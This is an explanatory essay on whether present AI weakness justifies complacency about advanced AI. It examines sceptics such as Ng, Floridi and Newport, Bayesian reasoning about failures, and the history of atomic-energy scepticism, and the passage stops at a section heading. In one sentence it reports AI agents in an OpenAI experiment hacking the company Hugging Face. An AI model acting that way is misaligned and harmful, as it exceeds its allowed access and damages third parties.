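# Whether scepticism about current AI justifies complacency about future AI

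## What does the argument from present weakness to low concern say?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that requires intelligence when people do it. Most public argument about AI now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text and can converse, write and program. The companies that make these models expect far stronger systems to follow, and some of their employees fear the result. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, left Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and warned publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* attributed the resulting alarm to a myth that the industry had cultivated about its own powers. According to the article, the harms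 that deserve attention are lost jobs, disinformation and the power of a few firms.

Many people reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument, that AI is overrated and so advanced AI is nothing to worry about yet. For example, someone asks a chatbot for a reading list, finds that two of the books do not exist, and decides that a machine like this is not going to take over anything. Everyday experience gives this reasoning some support, since a car that will not start is not going to run anyone over. But the worry about advanced AI is about different systems, which nobody has built.

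### The argument in premises

Hype is publicity that overstates what a system can do. Capability scepticism is the view that present AI systems are much less able or reliable than their promoters say. It comes in degrees. Quillette's *Terminators and Parrots*, for example, accepts that language models have achieved real feats in translation and medical diagnosis and that they do more than return their training data, but denies that they can reason or plan across many domains. Advanced AI means future systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, however they are built. Complacency means neither preparing for a danger nor watching for it, so a householder who thinks a fire unlikely but keeps a smoke alarm is not complacent.

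With those terms fixed, the argument runs as follows.

1. Current AI systems are weak.
2. If AI systems are weak now, advanced AI is far off or will never come.
3. A distant or doubtful danger needs no attention now.
4. So the dangers of advanced AI need no attention now.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, but capability scepticism supplies only the first. Even if the sceptics are right about every invented reference and failed task, we need premise 2 to conclude anything about the systems of 2040. Premise 2 is a claim about how technologies develop, and the evidence for it has to come from the history of technologies and the rate at which AI is changing. Premise 3 is a claim about prudence that would apply equally to floods or epidemics. An excellent judge of chatbots may have no special knowledge of technological development or prudence.

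Assessing premise 2 also requires distinguishing how capable AI systems are now from how fast their capabilities are changing. Premise 1 is only about current capability. To estimate when AI will reach the goal, a forecaster also needs to know the rate of change and how much progress is still needed, and needs some reason to think that present methods can reach the goal at all.

Public impressions of how fast AI is improving can be unreliable. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many commentators were disappointed and talked of a slowdown. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that conversations about preparing for transformative AI would now "seem less urgent". The same article pointed out that OpenAI might have avoided the bad headlines by giving the GPT-5 name to o3, an earlier model. If so, part of the apparent slowdown came from the choice of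 name.

### Andrew Ng and overpopulation on Mars

The best-known statement of the argument comes from Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford and worked on it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In early 2015, a journalist asked him about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview listed by Robohub (2015). Ng replied that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that people might settle Mars in some hundreds of years, and that crowding and pollution might then kill some of them, but that working on the problem today would not be productive. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he used the comparison again at a San Francisco conference on 9 March 2016. A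 year later, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) quoted him as saying that fears of replacement were misplaced because AI was "still extremely limited today" compared with human intelligence.

Ng gives his fullest version of the argument, with all its steps, in a Quora answer titled *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* He starts from the limits of AI at the time. Almost all its value came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled, and labelled examples are scarce. He saw no "realistic path" from there to a threat. His third premise is that worrying about such a threat is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He draws a practical conclusion, that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom".

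In the same answer, Ng wrote that researchers hoped for a breakthrough in other kinds of learning, but that none of them could predict when it would come. He had likewise said in the 2015 interview that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and that he did not know. Not knowing when such AI will arrive does not support his comparison, which requires knowing that it is far off. The limit he named also proved less firm than it looked, because the language models of the 2020s learn mostly from unlabelled text. This does not show that those models are dangerous, but it does show that we may learn little about the next method from a bottleneck in the current one.

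Stuart Russell, a computer scientist prominent in AI safety, has criticised Ng's Mars comparison. In a reply quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), he observes that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas huge scientific and technical resources already go into making AI more capable. He suggests that a closer parallel would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe on arrival. Russell is right that the effort matters, since it affects how long advanced AI will remain distant. But effort brings a goal nearer only if it uses the right approach, and Ng claimed that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. The disagreement is about whether present work leads towards advanced AI, and neither Mars comparison settles that.

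Ng's second reason, that he did not know how to work on the problem productively, does not depend on how distant the danger is. Michael Littman, another computer scientist quoted in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's survey, compared specific safety proposals to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. This is a better argument than the one from weakness, because it would hold even if the danger were certain. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that safety researchers, including one of the survey's two authors, have published a good deal. Those publications show that work is possible, but not that it will fit the systems eventually built.

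### The same premise ten years apart

In May 2016, Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, granted in *Should we be afraid of AI?* that true AI was logically possible but called it utterly implausible (Floridi, 2016). His main reason, more than any particular failure of existing machines, was that nobody had any idea how to begin engineering it. He wrote that "this means that we should not lose sleep" over an ultraintelligent machine.

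The computer scientist and author Cal Newport used nearly the same premise on 10 September 2026, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. "We have no idea how to create such machines," Newport (2026) wrote of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He added that it may be impossible, and that if it is possible, it still requires many key innovations. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and gives the example of AI agents in an OpenAI experiment that hacked the company Hugging Face that summer. His low concern extends only to superintelligence, and he wants outside intervention to stop AI experiments he regards as reckless.

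When Floridi wrote, the celebrated achievement in AI was a program that played the board game Go. Newport says that when he wrote his essay, millions of software developers were using AI agents every day. The premise did not change in between, which suggests that it rests on the claim that essential ideas are missing, rather than on how capable the systems are. That claim may well be true, but a chatbot's mistakes are weak evidence for it.

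### Improbable, distant, not worth preparing for

The phrase "distant or doubtful" in premise 3 combines three separate judgements: that advanced AI is unlikely to come, that it is far off, and that it is not worth preparing for. Neither of the first two settles the third. Young workers sensibly pay into pensions though old age is distant, and homeowners insure against fire though a fire in any given house this year is improbable. Overpopulation on Mars is not worth worrying about today, but that is partly because the settlers would see it coming for generations.

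Published sceptics differ over which of the three positions they hold. Floridi used the word "implausible". A Project Syndicate essay called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for something close to advanced AI, a "pipe dream", but allowed that it might arrive "one of these days", though not in the foreseeable future. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, argued from priorities, saying that AI's existing problems deserve full attention. A fourth position stops short of complacency. According to a comment in the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun held that human-level AI was not near and that people should talk about the danger but not act on it yet.

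Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made the most detailed inventory of such views. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, an earlier survey under the same title, sorts the objections into six groups, and the parts of the everyday argument end up well apart:

- "Too Far", "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" and "Something Else is More Important" are separate entries among the objections about priorities.
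- "Superintelligence is Impossible" is a technical objection.
- "AI Safety Can't be Done Today", which was Ng's second reason, belongs to a group about safety research.

The direct argument, that robots cannot endanger humanity because they cannot do some basic thing, appears only in a closing list of objections that Yampolskiy left for future analysis.

The two surveys also draw the line between scepticism and denial differently. In Yampolskiy's 2021 survey, a sceptic may doubt that safety research deserves any resources, while a denier rejects concern even about systems already in use. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy define a sceptic as someone who accepts that there is some risk, doubts its extent and wants more research, so a sceptic in their sense cannot be complacent. Both surveys are meant to correct the people they classify, and the later one sorts their views "by the type of mistaken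 thinking involved". They are therefore more useful for finding sceptical views than for judging them. For instance, Yampolskiy answers the "Too Far" objection by saying that safety methods may take even longer to develop than superintelligence. That is possible, but he doesn't estimate how long either would take.

### Four positions

Being impressed by current AI is different from being concerned about future AI, and people hold every combination of these attitudes. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that AI was built on, suspects that present systems have some form of awareness. Prospect reports that in September 2026 he called an estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of human extinction by AI within a decade "not unreasonable".

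In August 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House adviser on AI, said that "Doomer narratives were wrong". In a post reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he acknowledged that models had improved strongly, but argued that those narratives had predicted a runaway leader, while rival models had stayed close together. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) recorded his caveat that "this could change". By January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he was warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race.

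Gary Marcus, a scientist and long-standing critic of language models, also worries about what comes next. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he calls the models an "off-ramp" on the road to general intelligence and a dress rehearsal for later technology that may be harder to control. Floridi, by contrast, argues for low concern in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, writing that the machine behind IBM's chess and quiz programs "lacks the intelligence even of a mouse".

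| | Concerned about future AI | Unconcerned about future AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Impressed by current AI** | Hinton: the systems may be aware, and extinction is a serious possibility | Sacks: progress is strong, and the feared runaway has not happened |
| **Unimpressed by current AI** | Marcus: language models are a detour, but their successors may be harder to control | Floridi: the machines understand nothing, and true AI is implausible |

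Sacks reached low concern without premise 1, while Marcus accepts that premise but does not share the low concern. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey disagrees with premise 3. In Sparkes's Arabic article *هل يخرج الذكاء الاصطناعي حقاً عن السيطرة؟* ("Is AI really slipping out of control?"), he doubts that any current system is truly intelligent, but he considers the danger real, though limited, and worth planning for in advance, whether the system that poses it appears soon or in some years.

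None of this shows how many people fall into each cell of the grid. People who think chatbots are a confidence trick may well worry less, on average, about their successors. The grid also leaves out concern about dangers that AI's weakness makes worse. Marcus's most immediate fear is of mediocre AI, unreliable software with wide access to the world. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Bishop rejects the idea that machines will surpass people but accepts that the widespread use of autonomous machines poses an existential danger. Even a sound version of the argument would give no reason to dismiss these dangers, because its conclusion is only about advanced AI.

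### The mirror-image error

Enthusiasts and alarmists can make the same mistake in reverse. They see a system do something astonishing and conclude that advanced AI must be close and disaster imminent. They too are inferring when advanced AI will arrive from what AI can do now. The Next Web (2016), replying to Floridi, correctly said that something may still happen even if it hasn't happened yet. The article then appealed to the "unrelenting logic of Moore's Law", the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, and called the danger common sense. But faster chips do not by themselves supply the missing ideas that Floridi was talking about.

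Forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon need not involve this error. Quillette cites an April 2025 Google DeepMind report as an example of overheated expectation, but the passage it quotes expresses high uncertainty about dates. It calls the arrival of powerful AI by 2030 plausible and therefore favours safety measures that can be applied quickly. This argument for readiness is based on uncertainty and does not rely on a demonstration.

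Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy give a comparison for each error. They say that pointing to AI's present mistakes is like citing the faults of a dumbwaiter, a small hand-worked lift for food, to prove that skyscrapers will never have high-speed elevators. They also quote, and dismiss as unhelpful, the gibe that calling such work progress towards general intelligence is like crediting the first monkey to climb a tree with progress towards the moon. Both comparisons are persuasive because readers know what happened later. An observer who had seen only the dumbwaiter and the monkey could not have told which was an early step towards a greater achievement.

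## What does a technology's present weakness show about its future?

When a chatbot refers to a book that does not exist, the mistake is some evidence that advanced AI is a long way off. It is strong evidence if systems close to advanced AI would rarely make the same mistake, but very weak evidence if systems ten years short of advanced AI would make it about as often as systems fifty years short. Forecasters can calculate how much to revise their estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence.

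### What one failure is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives advanced AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, and then sees a current system fail at some task. She judges that the failure had a probability of 0.8 if advanced AI will arrive by then and 0.95 if it will not. The probability that advanced AI arrives within ten years and the current system fails is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The probability that advanced AI does not arrive by then and the current system fails is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The total probability of failure was therefore 0.16 + 0.76 = 0.92, and her new estimate is 0.16 / 0.92, or about 17 per cent.

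Now suppose systems within ten years of the goal would usually manage the task, so the probability of failure is only 0.2 if arrival is near. The 0.16 becomes 0.04, the total becomes 0.80, and her estimate drops to 5 per cent.

| Probability of failure if arrival is near | Probability of failure if it is not | 20% becomes, after a failure | 20% becomes, after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 17% | 50% |
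| 0.2 | 0.95 | 5% | 80% |

Most failures people cite in everyday argument probably belong in the top row. Chatbots went on inventing references while software developers came to rely on related systems, so this mistake can evidently coexist with a good deal of ability. About nine failures like the one in the top row would bring the estimate down to 5 per cent, but only if they were independent. Invented books, court cases and quotations probably have a common cause, so the ninth example adds much less evidence than the first.

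The last column follows from the same figures. A forecaster who puts the probability of failure at 0.8 and 0.95 must put the probability of success at 0.2 and 0.05, so a success would raise her estimate from 20 per cent to 50 per cent. Anyone who takes a failure as evidence that advanced AI is far off therefore has to take the repair of that failure as evidence that it is closer.

*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies partly on failures of this sort. It cites models' weaknesses on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of puzzles that people find easy, and elementary slips such as not understanding that an event in 2025 could not have caused one in 2024. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI, the older set. The post had called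 the puzzles a low bar, and passing an easy test is only slight evidence that AGI is near, even though failing one can be strong evidence that it is not. But once a model has passed, the old scores are no longer a reason to expect a long wait.

### When the wait never seems to get shorter

Some events give no sign of getting closer. A reader illustrated this with a twenty-sided die in a comment on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A player rolls the die until a 1 comes up, which takes W rolls on average. She always makes one roll, and 19 times out of 20 it leaves her where she started, with W more rolls to expect, so W = 1 + (19/20)W, which gives W = 20. Math with Bad Drawings' *A Probability Puzzle That You'll Get Wrong* (2017) gives the general rule that an event with probability p takes 1/p attempts on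 average.

Earlier rolls do not affect later ones, so the calculation gives the same result before every roll. Even just before the roll that ends the game, the player is right, given what she knows, to expect to need 20 more.

Statisticians call this a constant hazard, meaning that as long as the event has not happened, its chance of happening in the next period stays the same. If advanced AI depended on a single discovery with a 5 per cent chance of coming in any year, the chance of having it within ten years would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Until the discovery came, that chance would stay the same however long people had already waited. Systems built the year before the discovery might be no better than those built twenty years earlier, and their weakness would not help anyone predict its date. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay thought Go had been like this, with no sign that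 a solution was getting closer until it suddenly came.

Much progress, though, accumulates visibly. If a crew bores one kilometre of a ten-kilometre tunnel each year, then after two years it has eight left, and anyone can measure how far it has got. In such cases, present weakness is good evidence of a long wait. A third reader objected to the die analogy for roughly this reason, since people can study AI and learn more about it.

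The die example also assumes that the player knows the odds. Suppose she does not know whether the die has 20 sides or 200, and at first thinks the two equally likely. After 60 rolls without a 1, the probability that it has 20 sides falls to about 6 per cent. Researchers have been trying to build intelligent machines since the 1950s, and their long failure to build a generally intelligent one is likewise evidence that the chance of success in any year is small, or at least was small with the computers and money available in those years. But this evidence comes from the whole record, and one more chatbot failure this week adds hardly anything to it.

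### How far away it feels

Yudkowsky's essay on whether a clear warning of AGI will ever come also addresses people who say that AGI is decades away because they cannot see how to build it. He argues that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. Two years before he flew, for example, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away. Because the feeling is almost equally likely whether the goal is near or far, it should barely change a forecast.

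This bears on Floridi and Newport, who both argued from the fact that nobody has any idea how to build such a machine. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy treat the inference as a separate error, under the heading "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". But Yudkowsky chose his examples from inventions that were eventually built. People have also failed to see how to build things that still don't exist, and it presumably felt much the same to them. He grants that those who say "fifty years" are sometimes right. His argument therefore removes a reason to expect a long wait, but it doesn't show that the wait will be short.

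He also argues that the date depends on what the best-informed group in the world knows, while most people judge by what they know themselves. A researcher of average knowledge could think the problem enormously hard just before it is solved, because she has not heard of the ideas behind the solution. Someone who knows AI only through a free chatbot is even more likely to make this mistake.

A commenter whom the others call Sarah replied that this reasoning proves too much. She wrote that a secret laboratory could always be far ahead, but the absence of evidence for one is still weak evidence that none exists. Suppose, again for illustration, that a group on the verge of success would reveal some sign of it half the time. Silence would then halve the odds of a near arrival, lowering its probability from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent. Sarah added that new papers from the leading conferences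 disappointed her about as often as they impressed her, which she did not think would happen if hidden research were much more advanced than published research. This check is sensible, but it works only if leading groups publish most of what they find. It would also detect a hidden lead of several years much more easily than one of a few months.

Yudkowsky also argues that we can't predict when advanced AI will arrive by estimating how long it would take to build with today's tools, because the builders will have better ones. He asked people on Twitter to fill in the number in this sentence: one computer science graduate can now do in a week anything that the whole research community could do with neural networks N years ago. The most common answer was five. This is thin evidence, because he did not know the respondents' credentials, but his argument does not depend on the number. However,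 better tools help most with work that people already know how to do, and they may help much less if what is missing is an idea.

A researcher's sense of difficulty is an equally poor guide to a technology's future. Companies do not pay large salaries for work that a student could finish in a week, so leading researchers will always find their work hard, including in the year before they succeed. Yudkowsky sees the same sense of difficulty in the physicist Ernest Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of atomic energy as "moonshine".

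Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, reaches a related conclusion in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), but her aim is to explain why AI researchers keep expecting too much. One of her explanations, as summarised in the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), is that people assume that what they find difficult is objectively difficult. For example, researchers at Google DeepMind called Go one of "the most challenging of domains". Gary Marcus replied that charades, which people find easy, is much more challenging for a machine.

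Mitchell uses this argument against optimists, but it also applies to pessimists. If winning at Go does not show that a program is close to general intelligence, then failing at something a child can do does not show that it is far away. Anyone who thinks otherwise is assuming that machines acquire abilities in the same order as children.

Yudkowsky suspects that most confident statements about how far off AGI is do not come from any model of how the field will develop. He once asked a conference panel, whose members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One proposed a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking the dishes, and the other proposed a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences containing a pronoun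 that readers interpret using knowledge of the world. The best recent results on the schemas had been between 50 and 60 per cent, and a few months later a new one reached about 70.

The silence suggests that the panel had not thought much about what its view ruled out, but it does not show that the view was wrong. One commenter admitted that he could not make useful short-term predictions about machine learning, but said he could still make meaningful long-term ones. Someone who cannot say whether it will rain on Tuesday can still know that January will be cold. But anyone who claims that kind of knowledge about AI needs to explain what it is based on.

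### Early success is weak evidence too

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent much of his career criticising AI researchers for reading too much into their early results. He called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a term Mitchell traces to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People who commit it treat early success as the start of a continuous path to the final goal, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". The comparison with the tree-climbing monkey comes from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer. Mitchell finds the same talk of steps in descriptions of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its quiz program Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

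Bar-Hillel had seen this happen in machine translation, which he began working on in 1951. He organised the field's 1952 conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) recalls that the work "made great strides" at first. By 1952 researchers were simulating by hand programs that replaced each Russian word with one or more English words from a dictionary, and an expert reader who took enough trouble could understand most of the output. Programmers then learned to handle idioms and to save space in the dictionary. A publicised demonstration in 1954 led the Soviet Union, and soon afterwards most of Europe, to take up the work.

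Ten years later Bar-Hillel thought that the approach had reached an impasse, because translators use background knowledge to settle ambiguities that grammar leaves open. In the phrase "slow neutrons and protons", the grammar doesn't show whether the protons are slow too, but a physicist will usually know. Bar-Hillel could not conceive of a computer having any counterpart to this knowledge. Better dictionaries and more grammatical rules would not supply it, so the early progress had not been leading towards good translation.

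This was a much better argument than pointing at bad translations, but the conclusion he drew from it was still too strong. He concluded that the quality of fully automatic translation would "never approach" that of qualified human translators. He had titled an earlier version of the argument *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). Six decades later, Mitchell listed translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines. Deep neural networks, which learn from data, had produced the recent advances. Bar-Hillel had considered using learning machines for translation and dismissed the idea as, at best, premature.

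In 1962 it was premature, and anyone who had followed his advice would have avoided decades of disappointment. His reasoning was sound for programs built from dictionaries and grammatical rules, but it gave him no grounds for saying "never", because it did not cover methods that nobody had yet made to work.

Yudkowsky argues that early successes can also mislead because nobody knows in advance how much general ability a task requires. The impressive tasks that machines master first will therefore tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. He thinks that when Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned more about chess, which turned out to need little general ability, than about progress towards AGI. He took DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo more seriously because its designers had used fairly general methods. On this view, forecasters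 can learn more from a success when the method behind it also works on other tasks.

### Present facts that do inform a forecast

Anyone could predict that the monkey's climb will fail, because the tree ends. A fact about a technology's present state is useful to a forecaster when it gives a similar reason why progress will fall short, or when it helps measure how quickly the technology is approaching its goal.

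A technology's present weakness can be evidence about its future when the weakness comes from a known missing part. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, another forum post, argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly and efficiently, that current systems learn incredibly slowly, and that making them larger will not help. This is better evidence than a list of mistakes because it identifies an ability that advanced AI would need and that observers can watch for. If systems began to learn new work from a few examples, the premise that they learn slowly would no longer hold.

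The post puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. A forecaster who started at 20 per cent would need evidence about 250 times more probable if AGI is not near than if it is to reach that figure. She would have to be nearly certain that AGI needs efficient learning, that larger versions of present systems will not acquire it, and that nobody will find another way to provide it in time. If she is 95 per cent sure of each claim and treats them as independent, she is only 86 per cent sure of all three. If any of them is false, AGI may still not arrive by 2032, but the argument no longer gives a reason to think so. Bar-Hillel went wrong by ruling out other methods. Ruling them out for a few years is safer than ruling them out for ever, but it hardly justifies odds of 1,000 to 1.

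Measured rates of improvement also inform a forecast. Alongside its list of failures, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues that progress looks slow and incremental. That claim bears more directly on the 2030 date than any single failure does, and people can check it.

Sarah's 2017 comment shows how far rates of progress can help a forecast. On the benchmarks she followed, performance usually rose in proportion to processing power, which was growing exponentially. This resembles the tunnel, with steady progress in one domain after another. But she also believed that AGI would need new theoretical ideas, and said she could not predict how long those would take. That part of her forecast resembles the die, because more measurement would not have improved it. She was confident only that ideas already published in 2017 would not produce AGI within five to ten years, a period that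 ends in 2027.

A rate of improvement is also only as informative as the test used to measure it. Mitchell points out that researchers name benchmarks after broad skills such as reading comprehension, although the tests cover very limited versions of those skills and often let programs succeed by using shortcuts. A steep rise in scores on such a test may therefore be weak evidence of progress in the broad skill.

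Physical limits are the firmest evidence that a technology will stay weak, because no future tool will remove them. Nobody has to inspect a new perpetual-motion machine to know that it will not work. Advanced AI has no known limit of this kind, and human brains are physical objects that already do the intellectual work in question. Mitchell quotes a 2020 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ arithmetical operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, which he said might be very hard to create. Mitchell doubts the whole approach, since she thinks human intelligence depends on having a body and emotions as well as a brain. Her doubt is about what researchers would have to build, which physics does not settle.

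If AI improves mainly because developers use more processing power, as Sarah's benchmarks suggested, the supply of chips and electricity limits how fast it can keep improving. Evidence that those supplies were about to run short would give sceptics a stronger case for a long wait than any collection of chatbot errors.

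## Were physicists wrong to dismiss atomic energy before 1939?

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of drawing power from atoms were "moonshine". He was right about the methods physicists had at the time. Sceptics went wrong only when they extended that judgement to methods nobody had found yet. Less than twelve years later, American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Yudkowsky is one of many writers who now cite Rutherford's remark as a standard example of expert scepticism going wrong. People who judge advanced AI by today's AI are making the same kind of inference as those sceptics.

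### Why splitting atoms used more energy than it released

Nearly all of an atom's mass is in its nucleus, a tiny core of positively charged protons and uncharged neutrons. Physicists knew that nuclei held a great deal of energy because radioactive elements gave it off. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a sample of radium kept itself slightly warmer than its surroundings (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986, *Nuclear Fission*, a history of the discovery's reception). Einstein's equation E = mc², which relates mass to energy, later let physicists calculate how much energy there was. Four hydrogen atoms weigh 4 × 1.008 = 4.032 units and one helium atom weighs 4, so fusing hydrogen into helium would turn about 0.8 per cent of the mass into energy. In 1922 the British scientist F. W. Aston said that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner Mauretania across the Atlantic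 and back at full speed.

Nobody could extract this energy efficiently. Radium released it slowly, and nothing experimenters tried changed the rate. In 1932 John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, fired protons at lithium. Each proton that split a lithium nucleus released about 17 million electronvolts (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when accelerated through one volt). But nuclei repel protons, because both carry a positive charge, and most of the protons missed.

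In a 1936 lecture Rutherford put the success rate at one proton in a hundred million. If each proton carries a million electronvolts, a hundred million of them carry 10¹⁴ electronvolts, and the one that succeeds releases 1.7 × 10⁷. The experimenter puts in about six million times as much energy as the reaction releases. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts the rate at about one direct hit in a million, but even then the energy put in would be nearly 60,000 times the energy released. To break even, one proton in 17 would have had to hit.

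### Forty years of argument

Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had worked with Rutherford in Montreal, warned in 1903 that the earth was "a storehouse stuffed with explosives", possibly waiting only for a detonator. He soon recognised that in an ordinary explosive such as gunpowder, burning grains set off their neighbours, but a radioactive atom that breaks up leaves the atoms around it unchanged.

H. G. Wells imagined a breakthrough in atomic energy in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, Wells dated the fictional breakthrough to 1933. In April 1914, Rutherford told an American audience that human control of radioactivity did "not at present seem at all promising".

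The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would inevitably learn to use atomic energy, perhaps soon or perhaps after a century, and that scientists had to take responsibility for the consequences. In a letter that January, Rutherford assured a friend that he slept soundly, since anything of the kind would have happened long ago on "this ancient planet" if it were feasible. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected eventual success, but only after people had travelled to the moon, which they first did 24 years after the atomic bomb was built.

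Robert Millikan, who led the California Institute of Technology, was the most confident of the sceptics. He accused Soddy of having "raised the hobgoblin" of dangerous atomic energy, and was convinced that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork". He also had data from Aston showing that only the heavy elements would release energy when they broke up, and those elements made up less than one per cent of matter. Badash and colleagues answer that one per cent of the earth's crust is still a very large amount, and that Millikan had ignored the energy available from fusing light elements.

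Cockcroft and Walton's success led to newspaper stories about boundless energy, and Rutherford probably made his "moonshine" remark because such stories irritated him. The Associated Press found other scientists who agreed with him, including the physicist I. I. Rabi. Ernest Lawrence, who was building particle accelerators at Berkeley, was unsure of ultimate success but called it "purely a matter of marksmanship". H. H. Sheldon of New York University refused to believe that physicists had finished discovering new principles.

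Eminent physicists remained divided. When Einstein visited Pittsburgh in December 1934, a local newspaper reported that he thought efforts to release atomic energy were fruitless. According to Atomic Archive, he compared bombarding nuclei to shooting in the dark at scarce birds. In his 1935 Nobel speech, Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted that scientists who could build up and break down elements at will would also learn to set off explosive chain reactions. He based this on the pace of recent discoveries and did not name a reaction that would do it. Niels Bohr drew the opposite conclusion from the same progress, telling the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences in January 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become".

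As late as January 1939, an American government report classed the use of atomic energy as possible but "unattainable practically". The month before, chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei by neutrons.

### What Rutherford said about the future

Reporters worded Rutherford's remark differently, and whether it was a mistake depends partly on which wording is accurate. Badash and colleagues quote the New York Times version, while Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes The Times of London. The journal Nature covered the speech in *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), and newspapers overseas printed short cables such as the Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933). The physicist Leo Szilard recalled another wording in *England 1933*, a memoir draft from 1960.

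| Account | What Rutherford called moonshine | Limited to existing methods? |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times, in Badash and colleagues | Using atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" | Yes |
| The Times, in Backreaction | Looking for power "in the transformation of the atoms", just after a passage about firing protons | Only by its context |
| Nature, in *Atomic Transmutation* | Looking for "sources of power in atomic transmutations" | No |
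| Evening Star | The hope that splitting atoms would release "the mighty energy of Nature" | No |
| Szilard, in *England 1933* | Talk of "the large scale liberation of atomic energy" | No |

Rutherford himself probably limited his doubts about atomic power to the processes he was discussing. In a broadcast lecture in autumn 1933, according to the Hokitika Guardian (1933), he again saw little prospect of a new source of power "by these processes". People who read only the shorter accounts of his earlier remark would have taken it as a flat denial.

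In private, Rutherford was less dismissive. At a Royal Society event around 1930, he suggested to Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on nuclei might one day matter to the country's defence. Hankey took this as a real intuition, but Badash and colleagues find it hard to tell whether it was more than idle talk. The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction quotes, argues that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and disguised the prospect to postpone it.

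Rutherford's lecture of January 1936 counts against the theory that he wanted to hide the route to atomic energy. He repeated that proton beams would not produce a net gain of energy, but added that neutrons, which nuclei do not repel, opened up "new possibilities". Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had found that slow neutrons changed nuclei much more readily than fast ones. Rutherford said physicists still lacked a way to produce slow neutrons in quantity without using much energy. If he had wanted to hide this route, he would hardly have pointed to it in public. He probably thought existing methods were hopeless but kept an open mind about others.

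### Szilard's way round the problem

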